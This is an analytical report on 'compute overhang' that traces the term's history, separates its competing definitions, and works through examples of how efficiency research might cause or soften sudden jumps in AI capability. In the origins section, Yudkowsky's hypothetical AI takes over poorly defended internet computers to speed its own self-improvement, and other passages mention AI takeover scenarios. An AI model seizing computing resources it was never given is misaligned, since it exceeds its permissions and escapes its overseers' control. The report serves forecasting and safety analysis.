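# Compute Overhang: How Efficiency Research Done for Safety Can Raise the Risk of Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

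## What a compute overhang is

A compute overhang exists when far more computing power is available than the best current AI methods use. If someone then finds a better method, or a rule restricting developers lapses, developers can use the spare computing power almost at once. AI systems might then improve as much in weeks or months as people had expected them to in years. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry about such jumps because they leave little time to test one system before a much stronger one replaces it.

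People disagree about whether research that lets AI systems do the same things with less computing power makes AI safer. Some want more of this research because they expect better methods to gradually put spare computing power to use, leaving less of it when AI nears human ability. Others answer that large numbers of chips already exist, so a better method found now could cause the sudden jump it was meant to prevent. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because people use "overhang" for several different quantities.

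### Compute, efficiency and takeoff

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Researchers measure it by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations), or more loosely by the number of chips. Developers use training compute to build a model, and anyone who runs the model afterwards uses inference compute.

Developers can trade training compute against inference compute to some extent, since a model does better with many attempts at a problem than with one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a paper on rules that regulate models by their training compute, gives figures for this trade-off. Raising inference compute to 100 to 1,000 times the level that makes best use of a budget cuts the training compute needed for equal performance by roughly a factor of 100. In another case, an increase of 100,000 to a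 million times cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as 5.94 times as much training compute. So a developer with many chips for running models can get more capability from those models without a new training run.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how much compute different methods need to reach the same capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes it from hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, which improves with better chips. In this report, efficiency research means work on algorithms.

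Effective compute puts algorithms and hardware on one scale:

E = A × C

Here C is the number of operations used, and A is the efficiency of the method relative to a reference method with A = 1. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations by the reference method, and a new method then reaches the same capability with a quarter as many, so it has A = 4. If the developer runs the new method with the full 10²⁵ operations, effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵, as if the old method had run on four times as many chips. If the developer also uses ten times as many operations, effective compute rises to 4 × 10²⁶, forty times the starting point. On a logarithmic scale the contributions add, with 0.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) coming from the method and 1 from the chips.

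An example from outside AI shows how large each part can be. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, solving a benchmark production-planning problem became 43 million times faster. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

The formula treats A as a single number that is the same at every scale, but some methods show their advantage only with a great deal of compute, so for them A rises with C. The formula is also of little use for abilities that the older method could not reach with any budget anyone had. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of Go, where scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more to match AlphaGo.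 The paper suggests that efficiency on a given capability may often improve faster before the capability first appears than after it. Measurements that start from a known capability miss that early period, which is when a sudden jump would happen.

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In this report, a fast takeoff takes days or months and a slow one takes years, but other writers draw the lines differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A report for the foundation Open Philanthropy instead measures the time between the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the point where it could automate all of them. AI reaches each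 milestone only when it can do the tasks and there is enough compute to run a copy for every worker it would replace, so this definition of takeoff depends partly on the supply of chips. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI.

### Where the term came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, used the term "hardware overhang" in 2008 while arguing that AI able to improve itself would probably do so abruptly. He described two ways computing power could cause a sudden jump in capability.

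One was a sudden gain of resources. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that the changes it has planned would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds a legal way to rent far more capacity. Its methods have not changed, but every later improvement runs on much more hardware. Yudkowsky thought that even a tenfold speedup in self-improvement from 10,000 times the computing power could turn a stalled process into a runaway one, as adding uranium can make a nuclear pile critical.

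The other was hardware that had advanced faster than theory. Processors in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, whereas a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to use the faster device for thinking. Whoever worked that out would already have extremely fast machines to run it on. Yudkowsky added that a poor algorithm gains little from more hardware, even from a computer the size of the Moon, a limit that later discussions sometimes omit.

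In a 2010 talk at a philosophy conference in Munich, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg defined the idea more sharply. Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains that an overhang arises if software is the hard part of building AI. Hardware then keeps improving past the level that a human-level AI needs, so when the software arrives, its developers can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. Shulman and Sandberg used this definition to argue that AI would arrive more gently if it came early, and the case for using up spare compute grew out of that argument. A year later, the investor Jaan Tallinn presented the same idea to a wider audience. According to *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), he expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster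 than human-level intelligence required.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) took up the idea in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They supposed that chips keep improving while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". AI systems could then copy themselves across a huge base of cheap hardware until they outnumbered people, and might think thousands or millions of times faster. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, included hardware in a general model of how intelligence grows. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives the model as an equation: the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it.

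*Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave the definition that became standard. There is an overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare for a while.

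Readers of Bostrom soon objected that no sensible project would leave so much hardware unused. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that any AI that showed promise would already run near the limit of the hardware its makers could get. A commenter in the reading group made a similar point about cheap hardware and added that human-level AI would probably come from using every source of improvement along the way. Another replied that the right algorithm might fail completely until it suddenly worked, so there would have been no reason to devote hardware to it earlier, but conceded that the sudden success would still need an explanation.

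The objection is strong against the idea that developers would neglect to train on hardware they could easily afford, but much weaker against the possibility of running many copies of a trained model. Even if a developer uses every available chip for training, those chips are free when training ends, and they can usually run many copies of the finished model.

### Five quantities under one name

One imaginary developer can illustrate how the meanings differ. It owns 100,000 chips, used 20,000 of them for three months in its largest training run so far, and needs 10 chips to run one copy of its best model.

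**Overhang for running** is the number of copies that existing chips could run once a model exists. For this developer it is 100,000 / 10, or 10,000 copies. The number is large because training a current model involves processing trillions of words within months, while a single running copy processes far fewer in that time. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 LessWrong post by devrandom, estimated that hardware able to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as good as human professionals at nearly all cognitive work) could run a million or more copies of it at once, if the AGI resembled the language models of the time.

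That estimate depends heavily on how many chips each copy needs. After OpenAI released its "o" series, models that reason at length before they answer, devrandom thought the scenario was less likely because the first AGI might need a lot of compute to run, which would mean much less overhang. If each copy of the imaginary developer's model needed 1,000 chips instead of 10, the same stock of chips would run 100 copies.

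A compute overhang also raises a concern about proliferation, separate from the concern about speed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines a hardware overhang as an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware for running AI. It objects to an overhang mainly because more organisations could then build a superhuman system. At worst, anyone with a personal computer could build one. The paper therefore sees some merit in large, well-funded teams buying hardware early and staying at the hardware frontier, so that one of them builds such a system first. People who fear proliferation and people who fear a rapid takeoff can agree that an overhang is dangerous but want quite different responses to it.

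**Overhang for training** is how much larger the largest training run could quickly become. A convenient measure is

log₁₀(reachable compute / compute used)

which gives the answer in orders of magnitude. The imaginary developer could put all 100,000 chips into a three-month run, five times as much as before, so its overhang is log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman used the term in this way: an overhang exists to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, above all by scaling up training compute. The words "were allowed to" bring in regulation, and with it the worry that a pause on large training runs would let an overhang build up.

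This overhang can shrink even as the stock of chips grows. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. It also noted that laboratories might still enlarge their training runs fivefold a year. At those rates, the ratio of the stock to the largest run would shrink by a factor of about 2.3 each year, and the imaginary developer's fivefold gap would close in about two years. After that, its training runs could grow no faster than its supply of chips.

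**Room for self-improvement** is how much better AI systems could make their own algorithms after they reach human level, with no additional chips. It concerns A in the formula above, with C held fixed. Tom Davidson, who models takeoff, counts software as having doubled when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI system. The key number in his models, r, is how many times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. As AI systems do more of the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

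*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 analysis, puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. At that rate, if there were room for a thousandfold gain, it would equal three years of ordinary progress, and a millionfold gain would equal six. The analysis cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain might correspond to 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and considerably more capable. On that estimate, 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts would become 30 million superhuman ones.

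AI systems might not be able to use this room for improvement on a fixed stock of chips, because better algorithms come partly from experiments, and experiments need compute. Forethought, a research group that studies software intelligence explosions, counts this among the strongest objections to them in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the objection holds, even a large gap between present algorithms and the best possible ones would close slowly.

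**Software overhang** is a stock of methods that are known but not yet fully used. Giving a model many attempts at each problem was part of this overhang until developers widely adopted it. The overhang can be large even when all the chips are busy, because developers have yet to adopt the methods. It can also differ between developers. A method that one company uses daily is part of a competitor's software overhang if the competitor has read about it but not yet built it.

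In business writing, **capability overhang** usually means that models can do more than the products built on them make use of. Ben Thompson used the phrase in September 2026 in *Frontier Overhangs*, published in the technology industry newsletter Stratechery. He had earlier observed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 became far more useful through changes to Claude Code, the program that wraps the model and lets it act. Those changes fixed a shortfall in the product without any further training.

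Thompson was commenting on a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the frontier of AI development. Thompson argues that rapid model improvement creates overhangs, so a slowdown would reduce them and give the leading companies time to catch up with their own models. In the debate about training compute, the usual fear is that a slowdown would make the overhang grow. Readers following the argument over the 2026 slowdown proposals therefore have to check which kind of overhang a writer means.

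### The proposal to drop the term

In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) suggested that people stop using the phrase or define it every time, because researchers used it in several ways and friends who were asked for a definition disagreed. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition was useless because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so the statement means nothing until someone specifies the methods. If the field wanted one official definition, Stein-Perlman thought the best candidate was how much the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up.

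Most of the replies agreed that the phrase was confusing but disagreed about what was worth keeping. One commenter listed several things they had used it to mean, including the chance that a couple of hackers in a garage make a breakthrough, how quickly developers reduce the compute a capability needs once they have it, and the likelihood that controls on compute could change the course of AI research. These differ enough that evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

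Another commenter blamed part of the trouble on a change in the meaning of "takeoff". Bostrom used the word for what happens after human-level AI exists, while later writers, especially the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also included the acceleration before it. The commenter therefore distinguished two overhangs by when they occur.

A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that researchers could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before they have scaled training as far as they could at short notice. Current algorithms, with obvious adjustments, might already be enough to reach AGI with less effort than a Manhattan Project. Or they might lack only a few important insights that researchers have a realistic chance of finding.

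A post-AGI overhang is the room left for improvement once AGI exists. The commenter first described it as a gap in compute but, after a question from Stein-Perlman, corrected this to a gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a more efficient design trained with the same amount of compute. The commenter thought that, under this definition, earlier AGI clearly means a smaller overhang. The same conclusion does not follow for a pre-AGI overhang, and much of the argument for speeding up efficiency research depends on which kind of overhang its proponents mean.

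People continued to use the term in different ways after the proposal. In a later exchange on the AI Impacts blog, a reply described "inference is cheap" as an older sense that had become less common. The reply acknowledged that, because of the gap between training cost and running cost, one training run can take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's files being able to run a great many copies. But it said that small changes in the gap matter little for decisions, and that the absolute cost of running a model matters more. Devrandom nevertheless returned to the AI Impacts wording in a 2024 post, saying that it matched the original use.

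### Three cases that test the definitions

Chips that serve paying customers are the most common hard case. They are not spare in the everyday sense, but they can count toward an overhang under both the AI Impacts definition, which covers hardware that developers can divert, and Stein-Perlman's, which is based on what developers could do if they wanted to. A chip that answers customers' questions today counts if it could join a training run next month. Thompson argued in 2026 that AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use so much compute that developers need all the compute under construction. If only idle chips counted, there might be almost no overhang anywhere.

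That rule is more useful, because a jump in capability would give developers a reason to divert chips. But its estimate should be reduced to reflect what they would lose by doing so. If 60,000 of the imaginary developer's chips serve customers under contract, it can reach 100,000 chips only by giving up that revenue and perhaps breaking those contracts. This problem mostly disappears for running copies, since the chips are already running a model and only need to load a better one.

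A measure of overhang means little without a time limit, because a developer may have chips on order. Suppose another 100,000 chips will reach the developer in nine months. Its overhang is then fivefold over the next six months but tenfold over the next year. Epoch AI estimated that each further tenfold increase in the scale of compute lengthens lead times by about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, on the trend at the time, to about 2035. So the chips that a rich developer could buy in principle are a poor guide to what it could use in a takeoff lasting months. The world's supply is a poor guide too. Stein-Perlman pointed out that forecasts and decisions depend on how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use, and the global total doesn't measure either.

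Methods that nobody has found yet are the hardest case, and the definitions differ on how to treat them. They don't affect the training measure, which is the ratio of reachable to used compute, and they aren't part of a software overhang, which consists of known methods. In the LessWrong wiki entry, the discovery itself creates an overhang if the new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. This definition covers the event people fear, but it is too broad. The entry presents the 43,000-fold gain in production planning as a clear example, though that gain built up over fifteen years and could have been quite smooth.

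Stein-Perlman's complaint about arbitrarily good methods applies here, because at nearly any date some undiscovered algorithm would surely need far less compute than the available chips provide. One of the replies made the idea more useful by asking how likely it is that a few easily found insights would make AGI possible with much less compute than the largest training runs use. This defines the overhang as a probability over a period of time. Nobody can calculate that probability from a count of chips, and two well-informed people may estimate it very differently, but it is the quantity that efficiency research affects most directly.

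### Efficiency research done for safety

How an efficiency gain affects an overhang depends on how the overhang is defined. Suppose the imaginary developer halves the compute that its model needs for both training and running. Each copy now takes 5 chips, so the overhang for running doubles to 20,000 copies. The overhang for training depends on what the developer does next. It rises from fivefold to tenfold if the developer trains the same model on half the chips, and stays the same if it trains a better model on the same 20,000 chips. If the developer responds to the discovery by training on its whole stock, the overhang disappears, but this causes the jump in capability that the research was supposed to soften. The room for later self-improvement halves, provided there is some ceiling on how good algorithms can get. People who say that efficiency research uses up an overhang usually have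 this room in mind, or expect compute use to grow steadily as methods improve, while those who say that it adds to an overhang tend to be thinking of the number of copies that could be run.

Three sorts of work come under the heading of efficiency research done for safety, and they rest on different reasons.

Some of it aims to use up spare compute early. In 2010, Sandberg suggested that anyone who thought a late, sharp takeoff was likely could try to remove the software limits on AI right away, though he expected this to be very hard.

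Other efficiency gains are by-products of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers who study how a model learns, or how to make it follow instructions, can also find ways to get the same usefulness from a smaller model, whether or not they are trying to save compute.

Finally, some people would rather AI advance through better algorithms on a limited stock of chips than through an ever larger stock, because chips already built remain available for whatever method comes next.

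## How an efficiency gain can turn spare compute into a sudden jump

People who fear that efficiency research could set off a sudden jump rarely spell out every step, but their argument has five:

1. Much more compute is within reach than developers put into the current method.
2. A new method keeps improving as it gets that extra compute.
3. Developers learn of the new method and adopt it quickly.
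4. They can scale it up in less time than testing, safety work and regulation need.
5. So finding the method, or publicising it, raises the risk from AI.

### Premise 1: more compute is within reach

Even the largest training runs use a small part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. Epoch AI also found that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, took a small share of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

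But nearly all of these chips are already in use. A developer that stops its experiments to enlarge one training run also stops the research that would have led to its next method. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the world's AI compute and uses a tenth of that for its final training run. A run a hundred times larger would need every AI chip on Earth for just as long.

Developers would still move some of those chips to a method that offered a large enough gain. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents part of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. With that kind of growth and some chips moved from experiments, a leading developer could plausibly enlarge its biggest training run tenfold within a year. A hundredfold gap would need another cause, such as a method that stopped improving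 years earlier while chip production continued.

### Premise 2: the new method can use it

Extra compute helps only if the method turns it into capability, and some important methods have done this much better than the ones they replaced. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the older LSTM design by a margin that widened with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a few such methods account for most of the measured gains in training efficiency.

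Many efficiency gains are more modest. Researchers often test ideas on small models because they take less compute to train, but an advantage found on small models can shrink or reverse at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of filtering training data. One paper found that filtering helps with small amounts of compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

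A developer may also be unable to use the chips right away, even if its method scales in principle. Epoch AI gives this as part of the reason OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. The newer gains came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI had not yet worked out how to make productive use of much more compute in post-training, and competition gave it a reason not to wait.

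But the argument holds even if only an occasional method scales, and a large stock of compute makes those methods easier to find. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. At today's scale, a good Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so anyone who tried one would notice. Researchers often can't tell from a small experiment whether a method will scale. Publishing a gain measured on a small model therefore carries an unknown risk that it will matter much more on a large one.

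### Premise 3: developers adopt it quickly

It seems reasonable to expect AI developers to adopt a promising idea quickly, because they compete closely and can try it on a small model before they commit to a large one. Andy Jones relied on quick adoption in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a LessWrong post of July 2020, when he predicted that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would lead Google, Facebook and similar companies to start $1 billion projects within months. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and as much again on capital projects, so any of them could have found $1 billion for a model 100 times larger.

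Nine months later, no company had announced a project close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, and Jones conceded that persuading the people with the budgets was much harder than expected. The method was public, and companies had the money to use it. A commenter on Jones's post had offered the explanation that Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories, did not share OpenAI's belief that simple methods would become powerful when scaled up, even though Google researchers had invented the Transformer.

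Developers are now far more willing to pay for scale. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is 10,000 times the estimated compute cost of GPT-3. But developers might still doubt a method from outside the current approach, as many doubted scaling in 2020, and spare compute could build up in the meantime. One convinced developer with enough chips could then produce a jump, even if the rest of the industry still had doubts.

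### Premise 4: scaling up is faster than preparing

A large training run takes months once the chips are in place, while governments often need years to write a rule and put it into effect. Some improvements don't require another large run. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson pointed out that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, often takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and that better prompts and supporting software often require no retraining.

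When a new training run is necessary, a developer with a much better method can shorten it. Davidson imagined AI researchers that had improved software 10,000-fold. A three-month run would capture the whole improvement, while a one-month run would capture a gain of about 3,333-fold and finish two months sooner.

The engineering may take longer than the run. Jones noted that connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500, and that testing new algorithms for this might take more than a few months. A hundredfold scale-up by several companies at once could also have used up Nvidia's supply. Developers learn from each run how to do the next, so a first attempt at 10²⁸ operations would probably go worse if nobody had tried 10²⁷.

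These delays are serious for a training run a hundred times larger, which might take long enough for testing and even some regulation to catch up, but much less serious for running more copies of a finished model. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for a sudden increase in the number of AI systems than for a sudden increase in each system's capability.

### From a jump to a higher risk

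If the first four premises hold, a jump follows, and there are good reasons to fear one. Sandberg argued in *Why early singularities are softer* that most societies would be unprepared, that there would be little time to make the AI docile, and that the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to compromise on safety. Forethought expects that if AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years, society would by default lack time to prepare for AI takeover, AI-enabled coups, or dangerous new technologies.

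The conclusion, however, is about one person's decision to look for a method or to publish it. Judging that decision means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. If another group would have found the same method a month later, the decision makes little difference. If the next discovery would have come two years later, the effect of the decision depends on how much compute would be spare by then. The argument therefore rests on an unstated premise that there would be no more spare compute at the time of a later discovery than at the time of an earlier one. Many of the people who want faster efficiency research reject this premise.

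### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the old method gains nothing from training runs above 10²⁶ operations, while developers could reach 10²⁸. Someone then finds a method that is 10 times as efficient and whose results keep improving with more compute, up to 10²⁸ operations.

The discovery raises effective compute from 10²⁶ to 10 × 10²⁸, or 10²⁹, which is a factor of 1,000. (Above 10²⁶, effective compute means the compute that the old method would have needed if it had kept improving.) A factor of 10 comes from the new method's efficiency, and a factor of 100 comes from spare compute that the old method could not use.

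To turn this into years, suppose effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, with a factor of 4 from compute and a factor of 3 from algorithms. These are round numbers close to published trends. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites growth of 4.5-fold a year in the compute behind frontier models and guesses that 3.5-fold is likelier in future, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a historical estimate of about threefold for algorithms. Then

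3 / log₁₀ 12 ≈ 2.8 years

of normal progress arrive within one round of training. With no spare compute, the same discovery would bring 1 / log₁₀ 12, or about 0.9 years.

The number of years of progress a jump represents depends heavily on the assumed normal rate of progress. MIRI's own estimate for algorithmic progress, based on models from 2023 to 2025, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. If the true figure were 16-fold, with compute still growing fourfold a year, a thousandfold jump would equal only about 1.7 years of normal progress.

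### Spare compute and total stock

Now suppose that the old method never stalled and that developers were already running it on all 10²⁸ operations. The new method brings its tenfold gain and nothing more, although there are exactly as many chips as before. The gain would also be tenfold if developers were using 10²⁴ operations, or 10³⁰. If the new method can use all the compute within reach, the proportional jump is

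J = A × (C reachable / C used)

where A is the efficiency of the new method relative to the old one. The total stock doesn't appear in the formula. A modest stock that is mostly out of reach of present methods can therefore produce a larger jump than an enormous one in full use. There is an exception for scale-dependent methods, because for them A is itself larger when more compute is available.

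A large stock of chips does matter in other ways, first because it can run more copies of an AI. In Davidson's toy calculation, the chips used to train an AGI could afterwards run it for 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one run through the model, which for a language model produces roughly a word. Even if the AGI needed 1,000 passes to match one second of an expert's work, those chips would do the work of 40,000 experts, compared with the hundreds of people who were then advancing the best systems. Ten times the chips would do the work of 400,000, whether or not the discovery had made each copy suddenly more capable.

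More chips also speed up the research that follows by easing the shortage of compute for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will put 35% of its compute into experiments, 20% into generating training data, and only 5% to 10% into running its AI researchers. With the same split, a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many experiments of the same size.

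Finally, a developer with a large stock of compute can move more of it from serving customers to research. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers and moved all its inference compute to training and research, the compute for those two uses would have grown by only 45%.

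According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, developers that can trade inference compute for training compute should allocate comparable amounts to each. A developer with an even split would double its training compute if it stopped serving customers, which is worth about three months of progress at the rate in the example. The transfer could still be huge in absolute terms. A developer with two million chips, half of them serving customers, could give its researchers another million.

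### Why timing decides whether a discovery helps or harms

The same method can cause a small or large step in capability, depending on when someone finds it. The example continues from the moment the old method stalls at 10²⁶ operations, with available compute still growing fourfold a year.

| When someone finds the new method | Compute within reach | Jump in effective compute | Normal progress it equals |
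|---|---|---|---|
| As the old method stalls | 10²⁶ | 10-fold | 0.9 years |
| 1.7 years later | 10²⁷ | 100-fold | 1.9 years |
| 3.3 years later | 10²⁸ | 1,000-fold | 2.8 years |
| 5 years later | 10²⁹ | 10,000-fold | 3.7 years |

In this world, efficiency research that leads to the discovery sooner makes the jump smaller. Shulman and Sandberg had a similar world in mind when they argued that early AI would arrive more gently. If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, and an intelligence explosion can at first go only as fast as hardware grows. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth AI transition.

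But they also thought software progress was slow because it depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be run one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten. If that is right, more money or staff for efficiency research would not bring the discovery forward by much.

The table also shows that a jump worth 2.8 years, coming after 3.3 years without progress, leaves AI slightly behind where steady growth would have taken it. Supporters of early discovery tend to leave this out. The late discovery is dangerous because it is abrupt, but governments could use the quiet years before it to write rules and set up testing bodies. Safety researchers could use those years too, though they would have no access to the systems about to arrive.

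Spare compute can also shrink over time. The imaginary developer in the previous section had a fivefold gap that would close in about two years. If someone finds a tenfold better method today, that developer can make a 50-fold jump, equal to about 1.6 years of progress. If the discovery comes after the gap has closed, the jump is only tenfold, equal to 0.9 years. In this case, doing efficiency research now causes the larger jump, so a safety-minded researcher would do better to wait.

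So people who agree on every premise can still disagree about what to do, because some expect spare compute to grow and others expect it to shrink. It grows when factories keep producing chips while the best method stalls or a rule limits training runs. It shrinks when developers enlarge their runs faster than they acquire chips.

Some methods give larger gains at larger scale, which is another reason to prefer finding them early. Forethought points out that a method that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain if someone found it later and used it with more compute. Delay would then make the jump larger even if no compute were spare.

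### A steady stream of small gains

The argument is weakest when progress consists of many modest improvements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described progress roughly this way, in a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He said leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold, and very occasionally about tenfold. At 12-fold growth a year, a 1.2-fold gain equals about four weeks of progress and a twofold gain a little over three months.

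Developers also enlarge their training runs between improvements. The existing method can use the extra compute, so little is left over for a new discovery to use. Publishing one more 1.2-fold efficiency gain adds to the general pace of AI progress, which may be a reason not to publish it, but it does not cause a sudden jump.

Small gains could produce a jump if they piled up unused and a developer then adopted them together, but the total gain would probably be smaller than the separate figures suggest. Forethought describes a test in which refinements to the Transformer gave only a 1.3-fold gain together, although their separate gains multiplied to 3.5-fold. Byrnes adds that hardware-specific improvements have a ceiling, because chips cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a program cannot store a number in less than one bit. This limits how large a backlog of such improvements can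 grow.

### One large new paradigm

The argument is strongest if AGI will come from a single new approach that needs little compute. Byrnes expects this, and argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a different kind of learning algorithm, like the one in the human cortex, eventually will. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such a system to human level, with a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. Training might take a couple of weeks.

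Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little further work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. Byrnes would expect the approach to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run. Byrnes also expects enough chips to exist by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems, so there would be plenty of hardware for copies. Takeoff would be even sharper if others learned how the method worked.

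If all this is right, the four premises hold easily, and scaling up takes almost no time because almost no scaling is needed. Limiting the size of training runs would do little good, though the world's stock of chips would still determine how many copies could run.

Critics doubt that the approach would arrive all at once. They argue that an early version would be inefficient and need a large cluster, and that developers would combine it with language models to get results sooner. Capability would then rise over several years as people improved the algorithm, much as Go programs took many years to progress from ordinary to superhuman play.

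Byrnes replies that any such account needs an obstacle that lets the new approach do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence for years, and sees no good candidate. The critics suggest that the obstacle is improving efficiency, because it could take a lot of research to get from an algorithm that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to one that needs the same amount.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives another reason to expect a smaller jump. A successor to language models would very likely still use neural networks, and probably deep learning, so it would share much of its history with present systems. The human brain proves that an efficient algorithm for general intelligence exists. The size of the jump depends mostly on whether people find the algorithm's parts all at once or one at a time, which is still an open question.

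### A gain that only makes models cheaper to run

Some research reduces the compute needed to run a model without changing its abilities. The same chips can then run more copies, but the worked example does not apply because no single copy becomes more capable.

The timing of this kind of gain matters because it affects what the extra copies can do. Davidson noted in 2023 that running Anthropic's model Claude 2 ten times more efficiently would mean lower prices and more copies of a system with a fairly limited range of abilities. Once AGI exists, a tenfold gain would be like enlarging a workforce from 30 million people to 300 million. If a researcher publishes such a method before AGI, whoever builds AGI later can use it too.

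Running models more efficiently also frees chips. Suppose a developer uses half its compute to serve customers and half for training and research, and the compute needed to serve each request falls tenfold. If demand stayed the same, this would free 45% of the developer's compute and nearly double the amount available for training and research. Demand would probably rise as prices fell, so the real gain would be smaller.

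Developers run models during training, to generate data and to let them practise on problems with checkable answers, so a model that is cheaper to run is often cheaper to improve. Much of the fall in running costs, however, comes after an advance at the frontier. Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation lets developers run many more copies of a model with an existing ability, but someone must first build the large model that has it.

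## What is known about efficiency gains and spare compute

The worked example in the previous section assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and that a new method could use a hundred times as much compute as the old one. Researchers have tried to find out how fast efficiency improves, whether the gains depend on scale, and how AI companies divide their chips. The rate of improvement is the least certain of the three.

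### How fast training becomes more efficient

For several years, the standard estimate was that the efficiency of training language models tripled each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each system's performance to its size, training data and release date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

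Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) reviews the later estimates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated a threefold gain. A second study by Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated a sixfold gain with its main method, and 10-fold and 20-fold gains with two others.

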